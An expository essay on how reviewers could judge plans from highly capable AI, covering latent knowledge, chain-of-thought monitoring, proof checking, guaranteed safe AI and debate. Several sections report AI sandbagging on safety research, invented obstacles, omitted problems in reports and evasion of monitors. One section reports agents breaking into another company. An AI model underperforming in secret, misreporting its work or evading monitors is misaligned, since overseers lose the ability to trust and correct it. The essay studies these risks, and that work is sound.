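The four cases help least with the gap in ability. In all of them, people eventually understood what had gone wrong, and usually someone with the relevant skill had raised a doubt beforehand. Frutiger knew enough to repair Syria's machines, and a Boeing engineer asked the right question about the sensor. The worry about very capable systems is that there might be no one with the relevant skill. Mathematicians have had a mild form of this problem with the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture,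 which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but a mistake there would have hurt nobody.

Critics of plan-only systems can reasonably argue that reviewers who failed with designs they could have understood will do worse with designs they cannot understand. Supporters can answer that the worst failures had ordinary, removable causes, such as a file nobody sent or a fee that rewarded the wrong answer. Both arguments favour the same first steps for a refrigerant company. It should pay its testers regardless of what they find, insist on seeing all test results, including failures, and keep on the committee at least one chemist who had no part in choosing the system.

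## Can a plan be made clear enough to judge?

An independent chemist can judge a refrigerant only from what the proposal shows and what the laboratory measures. A proposal can show four things. The steps are what people would do, such as which chemicals to mix and how much fluid to pump into each compressor. The reasons explain why those steps should give the company the result it wants. The predicted results are the system's forecast of what would happen, including effects nobody asked for. The reasoning is the process that produced the plan, such as the fluids a search covered and the reason for each rejection.

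A proposal can be clear about one of these and leave out another. The table shows what Midgley's team could have presented to a committee in 1930.

| What a proposal shows | For Freon in 1930 | What it helps a reviewer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A recipe, and an amount for each refrigerator | Whether people can do it, and whether it breaks a rule |
| Reasons | The gas evaporates easily and hardly reacts, so it neither burns nor poisons | Whether the plan should work |
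| Predicted results | Cold food and no poisoned families | Whether the effects are acceptable |
| Reasoning | The walk through the periodic table | Whether the search was careful and honest |

Even if the team had filled in every row truthfully, Freon would still have damaged the ozone layer, because nobody knew about the reaction. Transparency lets reviewers learn what the planner knows, so it helps most when the planner knows of a danger that they don't, as with GPT-N and the garage generator.

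### The summary

When Karnofsky described his tool to Tallinn in 2011, he imagined a display like the one in Google Maps. It would break the recommended action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The refrigerant committee might click on "year five" to see the expected leaks, then change the assumed climate and see the new estimate.

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that nobody knew how to build the part that explains the plan to the user. One of his examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If it recommended moving a pawn and a player asked why, the player would get a tree of billions of possible positions, with a score at the end of each branch. That tree is the full reasoning, but no person could use it. In his other example, a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer,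 and nobody can work out from the sequence whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

People can test the chess move and the protein without knowing the reasons for them. Reasons matter more when reviewers cannot test a plan, or can test only some of its effects.

Engineers might try to solve the problem by rewarding the system for plans that people understand. Yudkowsky thought this would cause other problems, and gave an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost. If the reward depends on how accurate the patient's beliefs turn out to be, this answer scores well. If it depends only on how good the outcome is, a false explanation scores as well as a true one that leads to an equally good outcome.

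Stuart Armstrong took the argument further in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. One very effective plan is to kill everyone, but its steps would be things like running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. Even if people could see every step, they would depend on the summary to learn what the steps add up to. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem".

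Armstrong's next difficulty is choosing a standard for good summaries. If the standard is that people will later agree the summary was accurate, a plan that damages everyone's brains until they agree would meet it. Engineers cannot choose a standard by comparing sample summaries either, because they would have to understand the full plans to know which samples are accurate. They could practise on small problems with known plans, but success there would not guarantee an accurate summary of a plan that affects the whole species. That leaves spot-checks, which he thought were weak but better than nothing. If one summary in 10,000 is false and reviewers check 100 at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding it.

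One reader objected that Karnofsky had probably imagined a tool that was more transparent and much less powerful than the one Armstrong attacked. The reader also suggested that a chain of less capable programs could monitor a stronger one, with each close enough in ability for the one below it to monitor. The objection is fair for a refrigerant, where the committee can compare the summary with measurements, but it is less convincing for a plan that people want because it is beyond their own abilities.

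Something like Armstrong's worry has now appeared in practice, on a small scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Reports that mentioned fewer problems may have earned better ratings, which would explain the omissions without a hidden aim. Even so, a committee that read only the report would not learn about the obstacles.

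### Short plans

If long plans are hard to follow, people could ask for short ones. In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined a system whose training strips out detail until only the plan's broad outline reaches people. He thought a plan might contain a component that cooperates with the people who carry it out and another that works against them, and that training could keep the hostile component small. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts.

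Yudkowsky argued that the danger came from how hard the system had to work to find the plan. A plan that could save the world would depend on many complicated facts, he said, so a slight error in the search would make even a ten-word answer wrong. Ngo asked whether a system might spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating its users. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

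A short plan can also be very specific. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, so a brief answer can pick out one strange option from an enormous number. "Fill your refrigerators with dichlorodifluoromethane" has five words, and every chemist on a committee would understand it.

A short plan is not dangerous just because it was hard to find, and neither is a chess engine's move. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky noted that people needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, and such a solution cannot hurt anyone.

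Yudkowsky's answer leaves out another advantage of Ngo's idea, which is that people fill in the details. If a system suggests only "look among the fluorine compounds", chemists have to choose the compound, make it and test it, and they will understand most of what they choose. The system has less influence over the result than if it had named the compound. But people can finish only the plans that were nearly within their reach, so an outline for building nanomachines would be useless to them.

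### The guarded diamond

Reviewers who cannot follow a plan's steps might judge its predicted results instead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why a display of predicted results could mislead people even if every prediction were accurate.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system runs the machinery, using a model that predicts what the cameras will record after any sequence of actions. It chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect, as predicted.

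To predict that video, the model probably had to work out that the thief would take the diamond. The report calls such information latent knowledge because it is inside the model but not in its output, and the problem is how to get it out.

An obvious method is to train a "reporter", a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

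- A direct translator finds what the model's internal state implies about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

The human simulator and the direct translator disagree only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly, so adding more ordinary examples doesn't help. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the cameras fooled the labellers in 1% of the training cases, the human simulator would match all their labels and the direct translator only 99%, so training would favour the simulator.

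For the refrigerant company, a human simulator would give whatever answer a good toxicologist would reach from the file. Its answers could seem expert and honest for years. It would fail when the system had predicted a harm that a good toxicologist would miss, which is when the committee needs it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work in the worst case, but they could describe a system that would defeat each method they considered. For example, developers could favour simpler reporters, but simulating a person might be simpler than translating if the model represents the world very differently from the way people do. The Center invited solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but did not consider the problem solved.

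Results from existing models are more encouraging than the worst case. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The best classifier recovered 89% of the lost ability to separate true statements from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. So the right answer can be detectable inside a model even when its output is wrong. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and a committee reviewing a refrigerant would have neither advantage.

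### Answers written for checking

It is easier to train a model to give clear reasons than to make honest predictions, at least where an answer key exists. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by training a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers and not for clear reasons. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, although nobody had trained the model to confuse them.

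The team then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions ended up as easy for people to judge as those the model wrote before training, and many more of them were correct.

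This training made the large model less accurate, a loss now known as the legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% when trained only for right answers. The method worked with verifiers trained with between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but suspected that a verifier can be too weak to verify at all. If so, people might also struggle to follow a system far more capable than they are.

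Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with their version of the older method got 22.3%. They suggest that part of this gap may come from not letting that model reason before writing.

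The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which happened in 43% of cases. Training therefore penalised the translator for making wrong answers look unusually convincing. This would help reviewers of any proposal, since weak plans would come with weak-looking reasons. But Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the new solutions easier to judge.

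Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. A company could train a system this way on refrigerants whose long-term effects chemists already know, and hope that the training carries over to new ones. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A reader can check that a legible solution is right without knowing how the model found it, which is what an explanation describes. A plan could therefore come with excellent reasons that had nothing to do with why the system chose it.

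### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A planner's chain of thought is the nearest thing reviewers have to its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that it offers a rare opportunity to notice bad intentions. Developers reward the final answer for looking good but usually don't reward the chain of thought directly, so it may contain things that the answer would leave out. For instance, when models exploited flaws in their training, their chains of thought sometimes contained phrases like "Let's hack".

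Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces might be informative. The first is that models tend to write out their thinking even when they don't have to, though this habit could disappear. The second is that longer calculations require it. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text, so for a longer calculation it must write down intermediate results and read them back. Planning a complicated crime would therefore leave some written record, though not necessarily one people can understand.

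An AI's need to write out its reasoning protects reviewers less when the harmful part of a plan is simple. Designing a new refrigerant might take pages of reasoning, but leaving a bad toxicity result out of the report takes hardly any.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring a model's reasoning trace by its legibility, which is how easily a person can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper advises developers not to train models on these measures, since a model could learn to produce traces that score well without being more informative. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that training a trace to look right could make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. They also expected traces to become less readable if developers relied more on rewards for results,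 or adopted new architectures that do more of the reasoning outside the trace.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of output. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as how much incriminating information the trace contains when the model misbehaves. A clean trace from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour, though the decline does not show that Astra misbehaves more often.

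OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the ability to evade monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit fits the argument from necessity, but it offers little reassurance to a committee worried about a simple omission, which may itself need little reasoning.

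In a more worrying case, the model had not been told to hide anything. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it met about 16% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as AI capabilities work and about 10% when it was described as safety research. One researcher, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence that the behavior was strategic. He thought Astra might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly.

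A plan-only system could do the same with a request it found suspicious. It would propose a worse plan than it could have, and neither the steps nor the trace would show why.

The change in architecture alarmed some experts more than Astra itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. A network that went through 100 layers four times could do 400 steps before writing anything, instead of 100. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could read none of the reasoning. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would stop scaling up if its ability to monitor models fell too far (TechRadar, *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*). He gave no threshold in the remarks TechRadar quotes. Mowshowitz quotes a later OpenAI report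 that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring even better in some tests.

Traces remain useful in investigations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led one of the investigations after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He said that a lack of traces would have greatly hampered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Investigators can read a trace slowly, knowing that something went wrong, while a reviewer has to spot a problem before anything happens. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty training rewards as another cause of unreadable traces and describes readable ones as good fortune that developers cannot assume will last.

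### Learning from a machine

People could try to learn the concepts a system uses instead of asking it to simplify its reasons. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that influenced its choice of moves, and kept only those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

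Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, they tried new positions of the same kinds. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, though nobody had given them an explanation in words.

This result weakens Yudkowsky's claim that reviewers lack the facts a superhuman plan relies on, because some experts can learn such facts. But the study had only four players, and the researchers had discarded concepts that seemed hard to teach, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess students can also find out quickly whether a new idea works.

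Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari reported in 2025 that a computer search had found 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. In simulations, the designs outperformed the best plans for the next generation of detectors. Many looked bizarre. Adhikari's team took months to understand one early design, which sent the light around an extra ring. The search had apparently rediscovered a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades before. The team still cannot explain some of the other designs.

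Nobody has built these detectors, but a reviewer could approve one without much worry. The blueprint shows every mirror, people trust the physics in the simulation, and a detector that failed would waste money rather than hurt anyone.

Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment shows more clearly what people lose when a design comes without reasons. He used artificial evolution to configure 100 cells of a computer chip into a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. A few of the cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. The evolved circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular chip. It also performed worse in another part of the chip and outside a temperature range of about ten degrees. Thompson could see every setting and measure every result, but he had no explanation that would have let him predict where the circuit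 would stop working.

### Where each kind of transparency helps

Giving reasons for a strong plan addresses Yudkowsky's claim that reviewers don't know the facts it relies on. If experts can learn and test those facts, as the grandmasters did, they can also predict when a design will fail. Learning the facts takes time, and experts may not be able to learn them all. Where engineers can write an exact specification, a machine-checked proof might replace the explanation.

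A list of predicted results addresses his claim that reviewers cannot trace what a plan will do. The owner of the garage generator would have learned about the bomb from an honest and complete list. To rely on such a list, reviewers would need a reporter that translates the system's knowledge, and nobody has a method for this that reviewers can trust when the system is more capable than they are. A complete list could also run to billions of entries, so someone would have to choose which ones the committee sees, which is the same problem Armstrong raised about the summary.

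Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot trace a plan's results cannot tell whether it is safe. Seeing the plan's steps helps in such cases, because reviewers can still check them against simple rules, like the one against releasing large amounts of a gas that never breaks down. But such rules work only when people can recognise what kind of action a step is. Reviewers could not use a rule against seizing power to catch an email whose effect on a politician nobody could predict.

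A system's reasoning is evidence of whether it is honest, and so of how much weight the other three deserve. If the reasoning trace shows an intention to deceive, that is a very good reason to reject the plan, but a trace that shows none is weak reassurance, and weaker for Astra than for its predecessors.

None of the four helps with effects that neither the system nor its reviewers know about. A more capable system would know about more of them, so its not mentioning a harm would be stronger evidence that the harm was absent than Midgley's silence was, provided the reviewers had some reason to believe it would report the harms it knew about.

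## Can machines check what people cannot?

A committee that cannot follow a plan can hand part of the checking to a machine. A proof checker is a program that checks whether a mathematical argument has gaps, regardless of who wrote it. An AI critic is a second AI system that looks for faults in a proposal and reports them to the reviewers. Proof checkers are far more reliable, but they work only on claims written as exact mathematics. AI critics can comment on anything, including a strategy to end a war, but people then have to judge whether the criticisms are right.

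### How a proof checker works

In formal verification, an author writes a claim and every step of its proof in a formal language. A checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The checker HOL Light, for example, has ten such rules and three axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof.

Proof checkers are large programs, because they also help authors search for proofs, and large programs have bugs. HOL Light limits the effect of these bugs by letting only its kernel, a few hundred lines of code, declare a statement proved. A bug elsewhere can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof, though it might stop an author from finishing a proof.

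*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof checked in the program HOL Light as more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review, unless a user deliberately hacks the program. That exception matters if an AI system with a reason to cheat wrote the proof. Reviewers can reduce the risk by recording the proof's elementary steps and replaying them in a separate checker, as Hales's team did with the main part of theirs.

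### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales finished a proof in 1998. It combined ordinary mathematical text with large computer calculations, and the referees could not check all of it. They tested many of its claims, found them essentially correct and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. The proof did not appear in full until 2006, still without the referees' complete certification.

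In 2003 Hales announced a project to produce a proof that a machine could check from beginning to end. The last large calculations ran in 2014, and the published account has 22 authors. They wrote a new version of the proof that suited a checker better, and revised it whenever the checker exposed a problem. Their theorem says that for any arrangement of non-overlapping balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1,

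number of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing both sides by r³ shows that this is Kepler's claim. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the left side becomes the share of the sphere that the balls fill, apart from a few at the edge. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as r grows. Someone who wants to rely on the result needs to understand only this one line and the definitions behind it, and can leave the rest to the machine.

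One part of the proof needs more than 23,000 inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to check. A second run on different computers gave the same results. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one. They also found a bug in the program that lists possible counterexamples. The bug had not harmed the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new one to miss two cases. So the referees were right about the theorem, although the proof they had read contained mistakes. Hales and colleagues claim to have verified only the new proof, not the original.

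### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems can now write both proofs and their formal versions quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

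On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, another proof checker.

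The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step if given a faithful translation of it.

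For the results without a Lean proof, mathematicians were in the same position as the Kepler referees, but with hundreds of papers arriving at once. If each of the 722 took a month to check, one expert would need 60 years. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean had not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

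Even when a result has a Lean proof, a reader should confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no placeholder that tells Lean to skip a step. The reader also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, but this can be quick. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release in which a file lists the main statements, so anyone checking the translation can read 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

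A Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example. For x ≥ −1, the expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate that argument into Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted it without revealing the error in the written argument.

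They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the written paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, whereas the Lean version needs five and follows a different route. They say that the written proof has not been verified in Lean, but not that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

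A committee that only wants to know whether a program can open a valve needs the theorem and can ignore the argument. But reviewers who learn from a proposal's written reasons, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, might see the word "verified" and trust reasons that no machine has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether programs finish. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a perfect general method, but people can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

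### Guaranteed safe AI

A theorem about packed balls doesn't depend on any fact about the physical world, but a claim about a refrigerator does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Bengio and Russell, describe a family of methods for extending proofs to AI systems that affect the world. Each method has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world
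- a specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that a vessel bursts. The AI system that writes the plan can be completely opaque, because the verifier checks only the proof.

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has run a programme based on this idea since mid-2024, with Dalrymple as the first director. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In 2025 ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems, and to give guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

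ARIA has since changed the programme's aims. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 statement of the new aims, Nora Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning and moved the money into open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. The programme ends in late 2027.

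ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need there is urgent, and software also suits the method. A program's text almost completely describes what the program will do, so there is less room for error in the model. Engineers have already verified seL4, the core of an operating system. Nobody has a comparable description of a physical system such as a kitchen or the atmosphere.

Critics object that a proof covers only what the model and the specification include. Ammann accepts much of this. As AI systems write more of the proofs, she says, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to check those most carefully. This would still save a great deal of work, because reviewers could ignore thousands of pages of proof. But somebody would have to decide which of a plan's effects belong in the model, and those effects would remain hard to foresee.

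### What could be proved about the refrigerant?

Suppose each refrigerator holds 60 grams of the fluid, and toxicologists consider the gas safe up to 10 grams per cubic metre. The company wants to prove that a leak could never poison anyone in a kitchen of at least 15 cubic metres. If all the gas escapes and mixes evenly with the air, its concentration is at most 60/15 = 4 grams per cubic metre, so the fluid meets the specification.

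The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the gas mixes evenly through the kitchen. Most refrigerant gases are heavier than air and can collect near the floor. If the kitchen has 6 square metres of floor and the gas settles in a layer 20 centimetres deep, it occupies 1.2 cubic metres at 50 grams per cubic metre, which is five times the limit. A child playing on the floor could be in danger.

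The company could also try to prove something about the whole atmosphere. Let M be the number of tonnes of the gas in the air. Suppose that refrigerators leak at most E tonnes a year, and that the gas breaks down at a rate of M/τ tonnes a year, where τ is its average lifetime in years. Then

yearly change in M ≤ E − M/τ.

If M starts below Eτ, it can never rise above that level, because when M reaches Eτ, breakdown removes E tonnes a year, at least as much as the leaks add. Mathematicians call a limit like this a barrier, one of the kinds of certificate Ammann has in mind. An AI system might search for a long time to find a barrier for a complicated plant, but a checker can confirm it quickly.

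If a chemical leaked at 1,000 tonnes a year and had a lifetime of two years in the air, the air would never hold more than 2,000 tonnes of it. With a lifetime of 100 years, within the range that Molina and Rowland estimated for CFCs, the limit would be 100,000 tonnes.

This limit requires no knowledge of ozone chemistry, and neither does the cruder rule against releasing large amounts of a gas that never breaks down. But someone in 1930 would first have had to think that a build-up of apparently harmless gas was worth limiting. The proof also depends on a measured lifetime for the gas and honest reporting of leaks, and it does not cover the substances the gas breaks down into.

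| Claim | The model it depends on | How the claim could fail in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's software never opens a certain valve | The program and the processor | A worker opens the valve by hand |
| A leak never exceeds the toxic limit | A kitchen with evenly mixed air | The gas collects near the floor |
| The air never holds more than Eτ tonnes | Leaks of at most E and a known lifetime | People dump old refrigerators and leaks exceed E |
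| The fluid does no serious harm | A model of everything the fluid could affect | Nobody can write the model |

Ammann suggests a more general specification, a limit on how much a plan may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The company could require that its new fluid add no more than one in a million to a household's yearly chance of a serious accident. The comparison is sensible, but it depends heavily on which harms people count. In 1930 doing nothing meant leaving sulfur dioxide in kitchens, so Freon would have passed easily.

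Ammann also wants software to keep comparing observations with the model after people start using a design. The company could measure the gas in outdoor air each year and investigate if its concentration rose faster than the model allowed. This would protect against some mistakes in the model if instruments could detect the gas and the harm came slowly enough for people to respond.

### AI critics and debate

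Most of what a committee wants to know about a fluid will never be proved, so the committee might ask another AI system for objections. This can be useful when the fault is obvious to anyone paying attention. Anthropic's automated check, for example, blocked most of the dangerous commands that its human testers approved. It is harder to know what to do with an AI system's objections to something people don't understand.

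The mathematician Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the most striking results in OpenAI's release. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, GPT-5.6 Sol replied that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This reply did not show that the result was wrong, and Lee would still have needed an expert to decide between one AI system's claimed proof and another's rejection of it.

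Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to make such disagreements more informative in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers to a question, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

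For instance, one system might claim that the fluid is safe for rubber seals and cite a laboratory test. The other might reply that the laboratory ran the test at 40 °C, while a compressor reaches 90 °C. The committee can settle this without understanding the whole design by heating a seal in some of the fluid to 90 °C.

Debate can save reviewers much of the reading because it follows only one line of an argument. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of which rests on ten more, the fifth level has 100,000 claims. In a debate, the critic picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge examines only five. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, a judge who could otherwise check only problems in NP could use a perfect debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and probably much more. PSPACE contains problems of the form "for every objection there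 is an answer", which resembles the claim that a fluid has no harmful side effects.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A weak program had to identify each digit from only six pixels, chosen by two competing systems. It identified 88.9% correctly, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models that had read a story, with judges who had not. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. In both experiments the debaters could see the evidence that settled the question. For a question such as a new refrigerant's long-term effects, that evidence may not exist yet.

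A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake among so many steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules under which an honest debater would not need much more computing power than a dishonest one. Their proof assumes that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not change the final answer, an assumption that may not hold for a complicated plan.

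### How much weaker can the overseer be?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a set of games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player gets an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. The paper finds that a system's skill at each game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range the system cannot really play, and above it further ability doesn't improve its play.

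They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

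Smaller gaps make each step in such a chain easier, but a longer chain has more chances to fail. If four independent steps each succeeded 85% of the time, all four would succeed only 52% of the time.

The figures come from games between AI models and from a theory fitted to those games, so they are only a rough guide to a real committee. Suppose that these rates were the chances of catching a harmful plan, that 1% of proposals are harmful, and that reviewers approve 90% of the harmless ones. With the debate rate, about 0.54% of approved plans would be harmful, roughly half the share without review. With the rate for hidden flaws in code, the share would be 1%, the same as without review. The second case more closely matches a plan with a deliberate trap.

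### Drexler's open agency

In a debate, a person listens and then picks a winner, a role *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as that of a passive judge. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, gives people more to do. He recommends "open agencies", which combine human guidance with many AI systems that each do a limited part of the planning and execution. He thinks the usual picture of advanced AI, a single opaque agent pursuing a goal, is a poor model for consequential work.

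At the refrigerant company, several systems might propose fluids without seeing one another's proposals. Others would look for hazards, estimate costs or simulate leaks. The committee would compare the proposals and criticisms, ask for more of either, and choose a fluid. Other systems would then help carry out the choice in stages. Each system would do a single task with fixed inputs and then stop. Governments plan bridges in a similar way, since no one person designs, criticises, pays for and builds a bridge.

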